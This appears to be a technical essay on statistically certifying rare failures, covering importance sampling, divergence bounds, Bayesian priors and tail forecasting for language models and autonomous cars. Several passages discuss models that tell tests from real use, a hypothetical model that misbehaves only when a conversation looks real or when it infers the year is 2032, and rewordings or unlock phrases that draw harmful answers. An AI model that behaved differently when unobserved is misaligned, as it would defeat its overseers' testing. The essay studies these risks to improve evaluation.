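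*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that the worst-case error of any estimator of KL is infinite at every sample size, even when there are only two possible inputs. This is because a tiny change in the probability of a very rare input can change the divergence without limit while hardly affecting the samples. Estimation becomes possible if the likelihood ratio is known to be at most $u$, a case that *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) also studies. With $S$ possible inputs, it then takes more than the order of $S/\ln S$ samples from deployment and $uS/\ln S$ from the test. If every prompt consisted of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, $S$ would be $10^{30}$ and $S/\ln S$ about $10^{28}$. Knowing $u$ would also make the estimate unnecessary, since the failure rate in deployment is then at most $up$.

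Large divergences are also hard to bound from below. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on KL valid for every distribution cannot be guaranteed to exceed about $\ln N$ with $N$ samples, even if the first of the two distributions is known completely. For a million samples, this limit is about 13.8 nats.

We think a tester with access to real requests should usually test the system on those requests instead of using the divergence. If 29,956 requests drawn at random from real traffic produce no failures, the tester can certify 99.99% reliability for that traffic. This method isn't available for a new product, which has no traffic yet, and the certificate stops applying once users start making different kinds of requests.

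### How far benchmark prompts are from real ones

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure was based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another but only about 0.056 to the user queries. Two standard measures of distance between distributions also separated the benchmarks from the queries, but the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the queries. Agreement between the benchmarks therefore wouldn't show that either represents deployment.

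These distances are not KL divergences, so they can't be used in the bounds above. Requests in a narrow set also resemble each other more than they resemble varied traffic, so the threefold gap in similarity partly reflects how narrow the benchmarks are. Kaur concludes only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. The study doesn't measure how closely they match real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary conversations. A benchmark of attacks could be far from those conversations and still close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

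Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real deployments, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

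An AUROC of $A$ is possible only if the total variation distance between the two groups is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$, which is 0.53 for the best model. By Pinsker's inequality, this lower bound on total variation implies a KL divergence of at least 0.56 nats. A shift that large could raise a certified failure rate of one in a million to nearly 6%. This is a rough figure for one mixed collection, and some of the separation has nothing to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for deployment transcripts came from which model had written them, and every judge rated Claude's transcripts as the most like real use. They correct for this only partially.

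### Failures tied to a condition that tests rarely meet

If a system's failures depend on a condition that is rare in testing but common in deployment, a certificate can be correct for the test inputs and still not predict the failure rate in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this case. One of its examples is a driverless car that was hardly ever tested in snow but is driven in snow on nearly every trip. We call such a condition a trigger and write $\varepsilon$ for its probability in testing and $s$ for its probability in deployment.

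The proof compares two systems, which we can simplify slightly. The safe one never fails. The unsafe one fails whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe one. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, a test of $n$ trials never meets the trigger, and the two systems then produce identical records. Their deployment failure rates are 0 and $s$, so any estimate made from such a record is wrong by at least $s/2$ for one of them. It follows that, for the worse of the two systems, the average error of any estimate is at least

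$$\frac{s}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Counting the errors for both systems together, instead of only the larger one, would double this bound.

Suppose that the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 and in half of all real inputs. A four-nines test of 29,956 trials misses it 74% of the time, and the bound on the average error is 9 percentage points. The certificate would be true, because the unsafe system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 test inputs, but the system would fail on half of the real ones. The KL divergence in this example is at least 5.1 nats, so the shift is far too large for a certificate to retain much value.

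Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. To make such choices useless, the proof scatters the trigger at random, so that every input the tester might pick has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of containing it. A test of $n$ queries then finds the trigger with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and the average error is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,(1-n\varepsilon).$$

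This bound is much weaker than the earlier one because it contains $\varepsilon$ in place of $s$. A trigger scattered at random is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. With 10,000 queries and $\varepsilon$ at one in 100,000, the guaranteed error is about two in a million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would overlook a trigger that is common in use. To show that, Srivastava must also assume that the deployment environment has information the tester lacks.

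The first bound also assumes that the tester has no inputs from deployment. If half of real inputs contain the trigger, testing the system on five of them would expose it 97% of the time. Another assumption is that the unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one on inputs without the trigger. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that typical trained models may not behave this way.

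A language model might be able to use "this looks like real use" as its trigger. Li and colleagues found that models have some ability to tell real use from tests, but they measured what models can do when asked, not whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. A model that misbehaved whenever a conversation looked real would also misbehave in any test that it mistook for real use. Even a perfect record on 413 evaluation transcripts could not show that such mistakes happen less than about 0.7% of the time, and a trigger must fire in tests far less often than that to survive a four-nines test.

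### Certifying several environments at once

Sometimes the tester knows the deployment distributions but there are many of them, such as different countries or customers. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that estimating a system's failure rate in each of $m$ known environments to within a margin $r$ takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of $m/r^2$ trials. Testing the environments together then takes no fewer trials than testing each one separately. In the paper's example, each environment has a single input of its own, so a result in one gives no information about the others.

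Overlap lowers the cost, because importance sampling lets the tester draw all the inputs from one shared distribution $Q$ and reweight the results for each environment $P_i$. The relevant measure is the χ² divergence, $\mathbb{E}_Q[(P_i/Q-1)^2]$, which is twice the order-2 divergence above. Let $V$ be its largest value over the environments, for the best choice of $Q$. Then the number of trials needed is at most of the order of

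$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{r^2}.$$

If each environment uses a different half of the same list of equally likely requests, $V$ is at most 1 no matter how many environments there are. Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence on $V$ is unavoidable as long as no environment puts vastly more weight than $Q$ does on inputs that are almost never drawn from $Q$. They also prove that the logarithm of $m$ can be unavoidable when $V$ is small.

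Certification, unlike estimation, can avoid the factor $1/r^2$. In the example with half-lists, no request is more than twice as common in any environment as under $Q$, so a failure rate below one in 20,000 under $Q$ means a rate below one in 10,000 in every environment. About 59,900 clean trials from $Q$ certify four nines for every environment at once, with no correction for how many there are. If the tester knew only that $V$ was at most 1, under the order-2 formula they would need to certify a failure rate of about one in 100 million under $Q$, which would take 300 million clean trials.

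The method extends to infinitely many environments if a finite list contains a close match for each of them. Wu and colleagues require a total variation distance of at most $r/2$, which is hard to meet when failures are rare. To certify 99.99% reliability, every environment would have to be within 0.0001 of one on the list, for the same reason that a small shift weakened the certificate so much at the start.

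For properties that work like rules, such as always adding correctly, Wu and colleagues prove that finite testing generally fails. Consider a system that takes $N$-bit inputs, and suppose that we want to know how many of the $2^N$ inputs it gets wrong, to within $M$. The proof compares a perfect system with one that fails on a randomly placed run of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs. Unless the tester makes more than about

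$$\frac{2^{N-2}}{2M+1}$$

queries, they will probably miss the run, and no method can succeed with probability two-thirds on every system. For adding two 32-bit numbers with $M=1{,}000$, this is $2.3\times10^{15}$ queries. Knowing that the system is small doesn't help, because a program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the run.

The number of tests needed is about $1/(4p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate on random inputs, so it follows the usual $1/p$ rule. Wu and colleagues also describe an exception for parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if we know that a system computes some parity function, five random tests will expose a wrong one 97% of the time. The tests can't establish that the system computes a parity function, because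 a parity function with a short run of altered answers would almost certainly pass them too.

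## Sampling where failures are more likely

Importance sampling deliberately tests a system on inputs where it is more likely to fail, then weights each result to correct for the difference from deployment. This difference does no harm if the tester knows its exact size. The method can cut the number of trials a thousandfold if the tester knows where the failures lie. But if the tester is wrong about that, a dangerous system can look safe without any sign of the error in the results.

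### The estimator and its variance

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be its failure rate under the distribution $D$. The tester draws $n$ inputs from another distribution $Q$, called the proposal, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i)\,r(x_i),\qquad r(x)=\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A failure on an input that is ten times as common under $Q$ as under $D$ counts for a tenth. The estimate is correct on average because $Q$ cancels:

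$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f\,r]=\sum_x Q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_x D(x)\,f(x)=p.$$

This works only if $Q$ gives some probability to every input in $D$ on which the system fails.

For the variance, we need the average of $f\,r^2$ under $Q$. The same cancellation turns it into the average of $f\,r$ under $D$, which is $p\,\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average weight of a failure drawn from $D$. Therefore

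$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p\,(\bar r-p)}{n},\qquad \text{relative standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar r/p-1}{n}}.$$

In ordinary testing every weight is 1, and estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million trials. Suppose the proposal makes every failing input 1,000 times as common, so that one draw in ten fails. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001, $\bar r/p$ is 10, and 900 trials are enough, a reduction by a factor of about 1,100.

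The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under $D$. Every weight would equal $p$, so a single draw would give $p$ exactly. But the tester would already need to know $p$ to calculate the weights.

### Why the lower bound still holds

Sampling from the same proposal also reduces the number of trials needed for certification. Suppose every input on which the system might fail is 1,000 times as common under $Q$ as under $D$. A system that fails at our four-nines limit of 0.0001 under $D$ then fails on a tenth of the draws from $Q$, so ruling it out with 95% confidence takes 29 clean trials instead of 29,956. The two-point argument still requires three nats of evidence, but each clean trial now provides $\mathrm{kl}(0,0.1)=0.105$ nats instead of 0.0001.

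To get this extra evidence, the tester has to know where failures lie. Probabilities under $Q$ can't add up to more than 1, so the inputs that $Q$ makes 1,000 times as common can make up at most a thousandth of $D$. The 29 trials rule out failures only in that thousandth, and the tester has to know from some other source that the system doesn't fail on the rest.

The tester also has to know the ratio $r$, since if the weights are off by a factor of two, the estimate is too. For a traffic simulator, the tester writes down both distributions and can calculate $r$ exactly. Nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular request to a chatbot, so the method is hard to apply to real requests. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate the probability of a particular answer, though.

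### Rare answers to a single question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to language models' answers. They first used ordinary sampling to draw 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models. For comparison, they took one "greedy" answer to each question, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. An automatic judge scored all the answers.

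| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of questions, not of answers. A question that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being counted. So does a question on which the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If the judge's false-alarm rate were one in 7,400, the figure would be 74% even for a model that never fails. The result for Olmo makes false alarms an unlikely explanation for most of the 74%. If the judge raises them about as often with every model, they can account for at most 17.9% of questions.

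To estimate each question's rate with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use as the proposal an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so an answer's weight is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability for the token divided by the proposal's.

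Such products can become very large. The method of Angell and colleagues can blend the two models at every token. With equal shares, each ratio is at most 2, but the product over 100 tokens could still reach $2^{100}$. The method can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Every later ratio is then 1, which limits the weights much more tightly.

The estimates agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because the comparison left out questions with no harmful answer in the 10,000 brute-force samples. A question with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if at least one of those samples is harmful, and the brute-force estimate is then at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high.

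A different experiment gives better support, because in it the estimator clearly found real differences between wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each question in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. They used importance sampling to find the wording of each question most likely to draw a harmful answer, then checked 100 of the questions by ordinary sampling. In 100 answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and to 61% of the selected rewordings.

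The smallest estimates remain unchecked. For one question, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was 5 in a trillion, while a rewording had a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. No feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm the first number, and a proposal that seldom produced Phi-4's most likely harmful answers would also give a tiny estimate. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers usually can't use it on commercial models. It also measures risk one question at a time, and extending the results to untested questions requires further assumptions.

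### Learning where the failures are

Testers seldom know in advance which inputs cause failures, but they can learn from the first few failures they find. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, searches a family of proposals for the one with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{fail}}\,\|\,Q)$, where $D_{\text{fail}}$ is again the distribution of failing inputs. Minimizing this divergence makes sense because the number of draws needed is roughly its exponential. Angell and colleagues use the method to choose the settings of their altered model, and Kim and colleagues use it to choose test questions.

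Kim and colleagues wrote nine templates for school arithmetic problems, with blanks for names and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, all equally likely, so the weights are known exactly. Failures clustered strongly. In a problem about juggling balls, one blank was a fraction with 31 possible values, and 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction was 2/7.

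The method starts by drawing every version with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, it collects the problems the model got wrong, weights them by $r$, and moves the frequency of each name and number towards its weighted share of the failures. At the end, it mixes some uniform draws back in. If a tenth of the draws are uniform, no weight can exceed 10.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. With the most votes per problem and a tenth of the draws uniform, the other 16 combinations of model and template had savings of 1- to 17-fold, and the median of all 17 was 4.6-fold. Raising the uniform share to 30% cut the largest saving to 85-fold. These figures use the number of learning draws that turned out to be best, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand.

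Majority voting greatly affects the saving because it removes random slips and leaves errors that the model makes consistently. On the fruit problem, the saving was 1.06-fold when each trial took a vote among four answers and 156-fold when it took a vote among sixteen.

Kim and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed 2.4-fold in failure rate, although both had near-perfect accuracy. Gemini's rate on the same template, 0.0328%, fell between theirs. But the order depends on the problem. On the juggling template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.052% of trials and Gemini had no recorded failures.

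All these savings are in estimating a failure rate, and they don't carry over to certification. The method starts with ordinary draws and doesn't change the proposal until one of them fails. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten rounds of 500 draws have a 61% chance of finding no failures. Discovering the first failures therefore still takes on the order of $1/p$ trials. The method saves work afterwards, since ordinary testing would take about $10{,}000/p$ trials to reach a relative standard error of 1%.

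When a model had no failures, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial bound and reported a failure rate below 0.00053%. This bound is based on a million draws, but the draws come from a stored pool of answers. For Qwen on one template, the pool held 16 answers to each of about 100,000 problems, enough for one independent 16-answer vote per problem. Using those votes as the trials gives an upper bound of about 0.005%, roughly ten times higher.

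### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose that a controller fails if a temperature reading is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 3 below it, and that readings follow a normal distribution. The true failure rate is about 1 in 720, and nearly all the failures come from low readings. A tester who knows only about the failures at high readings draws 10,000 readings from a normal distribution centred 4 standard deviations above average. About half of them cause a failure, and the reweighted estimate of the failure rate is about 1 in 32,000, with a 95% interval of about 4% of the estimate either way. The controller therefore appears to meet a target of at most 1 failure in 10,000, although its true failure rate is about 14 times that limit.

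The estimator is still unbiased. The chance that 10,000 draws include a cold failure is about one in 80 million, but such a failure would have a weight of at least 485 million and push the estimated probability of failure above 48,000. These extremely rare overestimates bring the average up to the correct value, while nearly every test gives an estimate 44 times too low.

This example is a case of a theorem that Arief, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2021). When a proposal covers only one of two failure regions, the estimate settles on the probability of that region, and the apparent error usually stays small. In their two-dimensional problem with two failure regions, a version of the cross-entropy method that could follow only one of them gave estimates about 50% too low, with a reported relative error mostly under 5%.

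Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain that with too few draws, the estimator either finds no failures or estimates the probability of a smaller event, made up of the failures that the proposal reaches easily. The sample variance reflects the error in estimating that smaller probability, so it can look fine. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that stopping when the estimated variance looks small enough is unsound in general, because for any tolerance there is a sample size by which this rule will probably declare success, whatever the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the result is more a reason to distrust the rule in principle than a prediction about ordinary tests.

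The KL divergence would reveal the problem if the tester could calculate it. Beh and colleagues prove that a proposal with divergence $K$ from the failures must produce failures at a rate of at least $e^{-K}$, but a high failure rate doesn't imply a small divergence. In the temperature example, half the draws fail, yet the divergence is about 27 nats, compared with 6.6 for ordinary testing. A tester who calculated it from the observed failures would get about 1.5 nats, because the cold failures would be missing. The cross-entropy method also can't account for failures it hasn't sampled.

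A tester can detect some omissions by averaging the weights over all draws, safe and failing, which should give about 1. Here the average would usually be well below 1, because readings centred at +4 barely cover normal temperatures. A tester who noticed this might widen the proposal to cover everything except readings below −3. The average would then be 0.999, close to 1, but the test would still miss almost every failure. Checking for a single dominant weight doesn't help either, because no hot failure in the original test supplies more than about 0.1% of the total.

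Mixing in ordinary draws protects better. If half the 10,000 readings came from $D$, about seven would be cold failures, each with roughly 3,000 times the weight of the heaviest hot one. But those 5,000 draws are no more likely to hit an overlooked failure region than 5,000 ordinary trials would be. If the region had a probability of 1 in 100,000 under $D$, they would miss it about 95% of the time.

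Missing a failure region doesn't always matter. If the controller's lower limit were −5 instead of −3, the cold failures would make up less than 1% of the total and the estimate would be almost exactly right. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. Under standard assumptions, and with a moderate number of draws, a proposal aimed only at the most likely way to fail gives a good estimate as failures become rarer. This is useful when searching for every failure region would take too much computation, but the tester has to know which region is the most likely, and the 10,000 readings centred at +4 would look the same whether the lower limit was −3 or −5.

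### Upper bounds on the failure rate

Arief and colleagues aim for an upper bound on the failure rate so that they don't underestimate it without noticing. Their method, first posted in 2020, assumes that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. For example, a car's safety might depend on how hard the vehicle in front brakes and how wet the road is. If the car stops safely at one combination of the two, it must also stop safely with gentler braking on a drier road, so each safe test rules out failure across a whole rectangle of conditions.

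The method treats everything outside the cleared rectangles as a failure. This region contains all the true failures, so its probability is at least the true failure rate. The tester also knows the region's shape, and can therefore find the most likely points in each part of it and aim the proposal at all of them. With many rectangles, the boundary is jagged and has thousands of such points, so Arief and colleagues use a neural network to draw a smoother boundary that still encloses every possible failure. In a simulation of one car following another, this cut the number of points from 5,644 to 42.

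For crash rates around 1 in 100 million, the method needed about 1,000 simulation runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. Its 1% relative error applies to the probability of the enlarged region, which may be well above the true crash rate, so the method errs on the side of caution. However, this guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme conditions, and Arief and colleagues say only that the car-following task is close to satisfying it. The theory also assumes normally distributed inputs. Requests to a language model have no obvious order from mild to extreme, so it is hard to see how the method would apply to them.

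Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain an upper bound without any assumption about where failures lie. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the inputs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from $D$, which limits every weight to $1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

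$$p\ \le\ \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The table shows how many draws this takes for a four-nines certificate at 95% confidence, with half the draws targeted. The first row is for a run without failures. The other rows assume that the targeting is perfect and that a system with the stated failure rate should pass at least 95% of the time.

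| System's failure rate | Ordinary test | Bound of Dietrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 172,000 |
| $p/2$ | 314,000 | 350,000 |
| $0.9\,p$ | 10.3 million | 1.8 million |

Certifying a perfect system takes more draws with targeting than without it. This is partly because the formula is loose, but even a better formula couldn't bring the number below what the ordinary test needs. A bad system might fail only on inputs that the targeted draws never include, so only the ordinary half of the sample could contain a failure. By the two-point argument, any test that always passes a perfect system then needs about 59,900 draws, twice the usual number.

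The bound does much better when the system's failure rate is close to the limit. The ordinary test needs most of its trials there to average out chance variation in the number of failures, and good targeting removes most of that variation. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for the binomial bound. DNV, an assurance company that took part in the research, adds in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the certificate's reliability depends on how accurate the simulator and the assumed distribution of operating conditions are.

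## Replacing tests with priors, extrapolation, model internals or proof

The minimum of about $3/p$ clean trials applies to a tester who has only yes/no results and assumes nothing about the system. A tester who knows more can use fewer trials, as long as that knowledge is correct. It might be well-founded confidence in the design, a pattern in how close the system comes to failing, an understanding of how the system works internally, or a mathematical proof.

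### Prior confidence in the design

Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone with no prior opinion must see a billion failure-free hours to expect a billion more. A carmaker usually has a prior opinion, because it has run simulations and checked the subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. To use that opinion in Bayes' theorem, it would normally have to specify a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Nobody can justify so much detail, and when the test data contain few or no failures, the invented details largely determine the answer.

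Zhao, Strigini and colleagues avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them. Their main example has two beliefs. The first is that, with probability $\theta$, the car already meets the developers' engineering goal, a death rate of at most $\epsilon$ per mile. The second is that no car can have a death rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

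If the car drives $n$ miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above the target rate $p$, where a bad car is hardest to detect. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the car meets the target:

$$c=\frac{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}+(1-\theta)e^{-np}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{c}{1-c}-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right).$$

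Each clean mile adds $p-\epsilon$ nats of evidence. Reaching 95% confidence from even odds takes 2.94 nats. A prior confidence of 90% supplies 2.20 of them, leaving 0.75 for the road test. The table uses the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the target and a hundredth of that as the engineering goal. The figures for 10% and 90% are from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the formula.

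| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles, so a prior confidence $\theta$ of 90% cuts the driving by three-quarters. But raising $\theta$ to 95% removes the road test entirely, and such a fine distinction seems hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. Distinguishing a 90% share from a 95% share would take roughly 300 earlier systems with known outcomes.

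The road test can't correct a prior that is too optimistic, because a clean record looks the same whether or not the prior is right. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so its chance of being falsely certified is 47% rather than 5%. If one in ten cars developed this way is that dangerous, about 5% of the certified cars will be too, as intended, but if half are, the share rises to about a third.

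A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles with 90% prior confidence, a car needs 186 million miles without a death, compared with 727 million under the zero-failure rule. With one death, it needs 3.88 billion miles, while the exact binomial test needs 1.15 billion. The worst prior now places the good car at the floor of $10^{-15}$, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not good. Raising the floor to $10^{-12}$ would cut the requirement to 2.2 billion miles, but nobody can measure either floor. With Waymo's two fatal crashes and the original floor, showing that its cars beat the human rate would take about 3 billion miles.

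The method also shows how much an old version's record counts toward certifying a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no road test. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version drove. A longer record for the old version reduces the miles required of the new one only up to a point. With an extremely good record, the requirement starts to rise again, because the worst case is then that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it worse.

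No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low. The worst prior also depends on the measure being calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, to calculate another, such as the expected failure rate, can give an answer that is too optimistic.

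### Extrapolating from near misses

A yes/no score does not show how close a language model came to failing. A model may refuse a harmful request when the tester sends it, yet comply once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and use these probabilities to forecast failures that did not occur in the test.

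Their method gives each query with elicitation probability $u$ the score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln u)$, which rises with $u$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large random sample follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

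For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. Between these two points, $-\ln u$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The line predicts it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

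To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for up to about a thousand times as many queries. The table shows their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas their method fits a line to the ten highest.

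| Forecast | Typical error of the tail method | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the test had 900 queries and the deployment had 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they can't serve as certificates with 95% confidence, and the method doesn't include a margin of error that would correct for this.

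Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any useful instructions, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and estimating a very small probability $p$ this way again requires on the order of $1/p$ samples for each query.

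The forecasts depend on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as test queries, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. They also depend on the riskiest queries in deployment being more extreme versions of those in the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always unlocks the model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, while a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of including it. The ten highest test scores may still lie on a straight line. We therefore think a reassuring forecast is weak grounds for certifying a model, though an alarming one is a good reason to fix it before release.

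### Estimating failures from the inside

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate failure rates from a model's internal computation, even when nobody can find an input that causes a failure. In one of its illustrations, an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and for each of these respects there is a feature inside the model that is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the failure rate is

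$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

No feasible number of trials could support such a figure. It rests instead on the assumption that the features appear independently. If the 20 features always appeared together, the failure rate would be 1%. Engineers also assumed that separately written programs fail independently, until Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted it.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a reason to take the risk. Its example is a model that behaves well unless it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the misbehavior with inputs alone, a tester would have to forge convincing documents from 2032. A tester who can examine the model's internals might instead notice that a few neurons respond to different clues about the date, and that the model would misbehave if they all fired together.

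In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC tested several methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular target token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each distribution, ARC picked 256 target tokens with failure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

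Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled an input token more often if the model's gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes in the input) suggested that the token made the target output more likely. The other moved from input to input by replacing one token at a time, which let it find tokens that mattered only in combination.

The other two methods used what ARC calls activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failing input. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recorded the model's activations just before the final step, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,000 runs, this produced about four billion artificial activations, enough to contain events as rare as one in a billion.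 The method works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the normal curve. Treating input tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and searching for combinations worked better on the larger ones. ARC still considers activation extrapolation promising, because some failing inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model scrambled its input with the cryptographic function SHA-256, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but we could still estimate that output's probability as about $2^{-256}$ by treating the function's output as random.

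*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) weakens the case for importance sampling. ARC had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. ARC needed the adjustment because its scoring formula gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, and they no longer came first under a scoring formula that can handle zeros. An estimate of zero is the worst error for certification, because it makes a possible failure look impossible.

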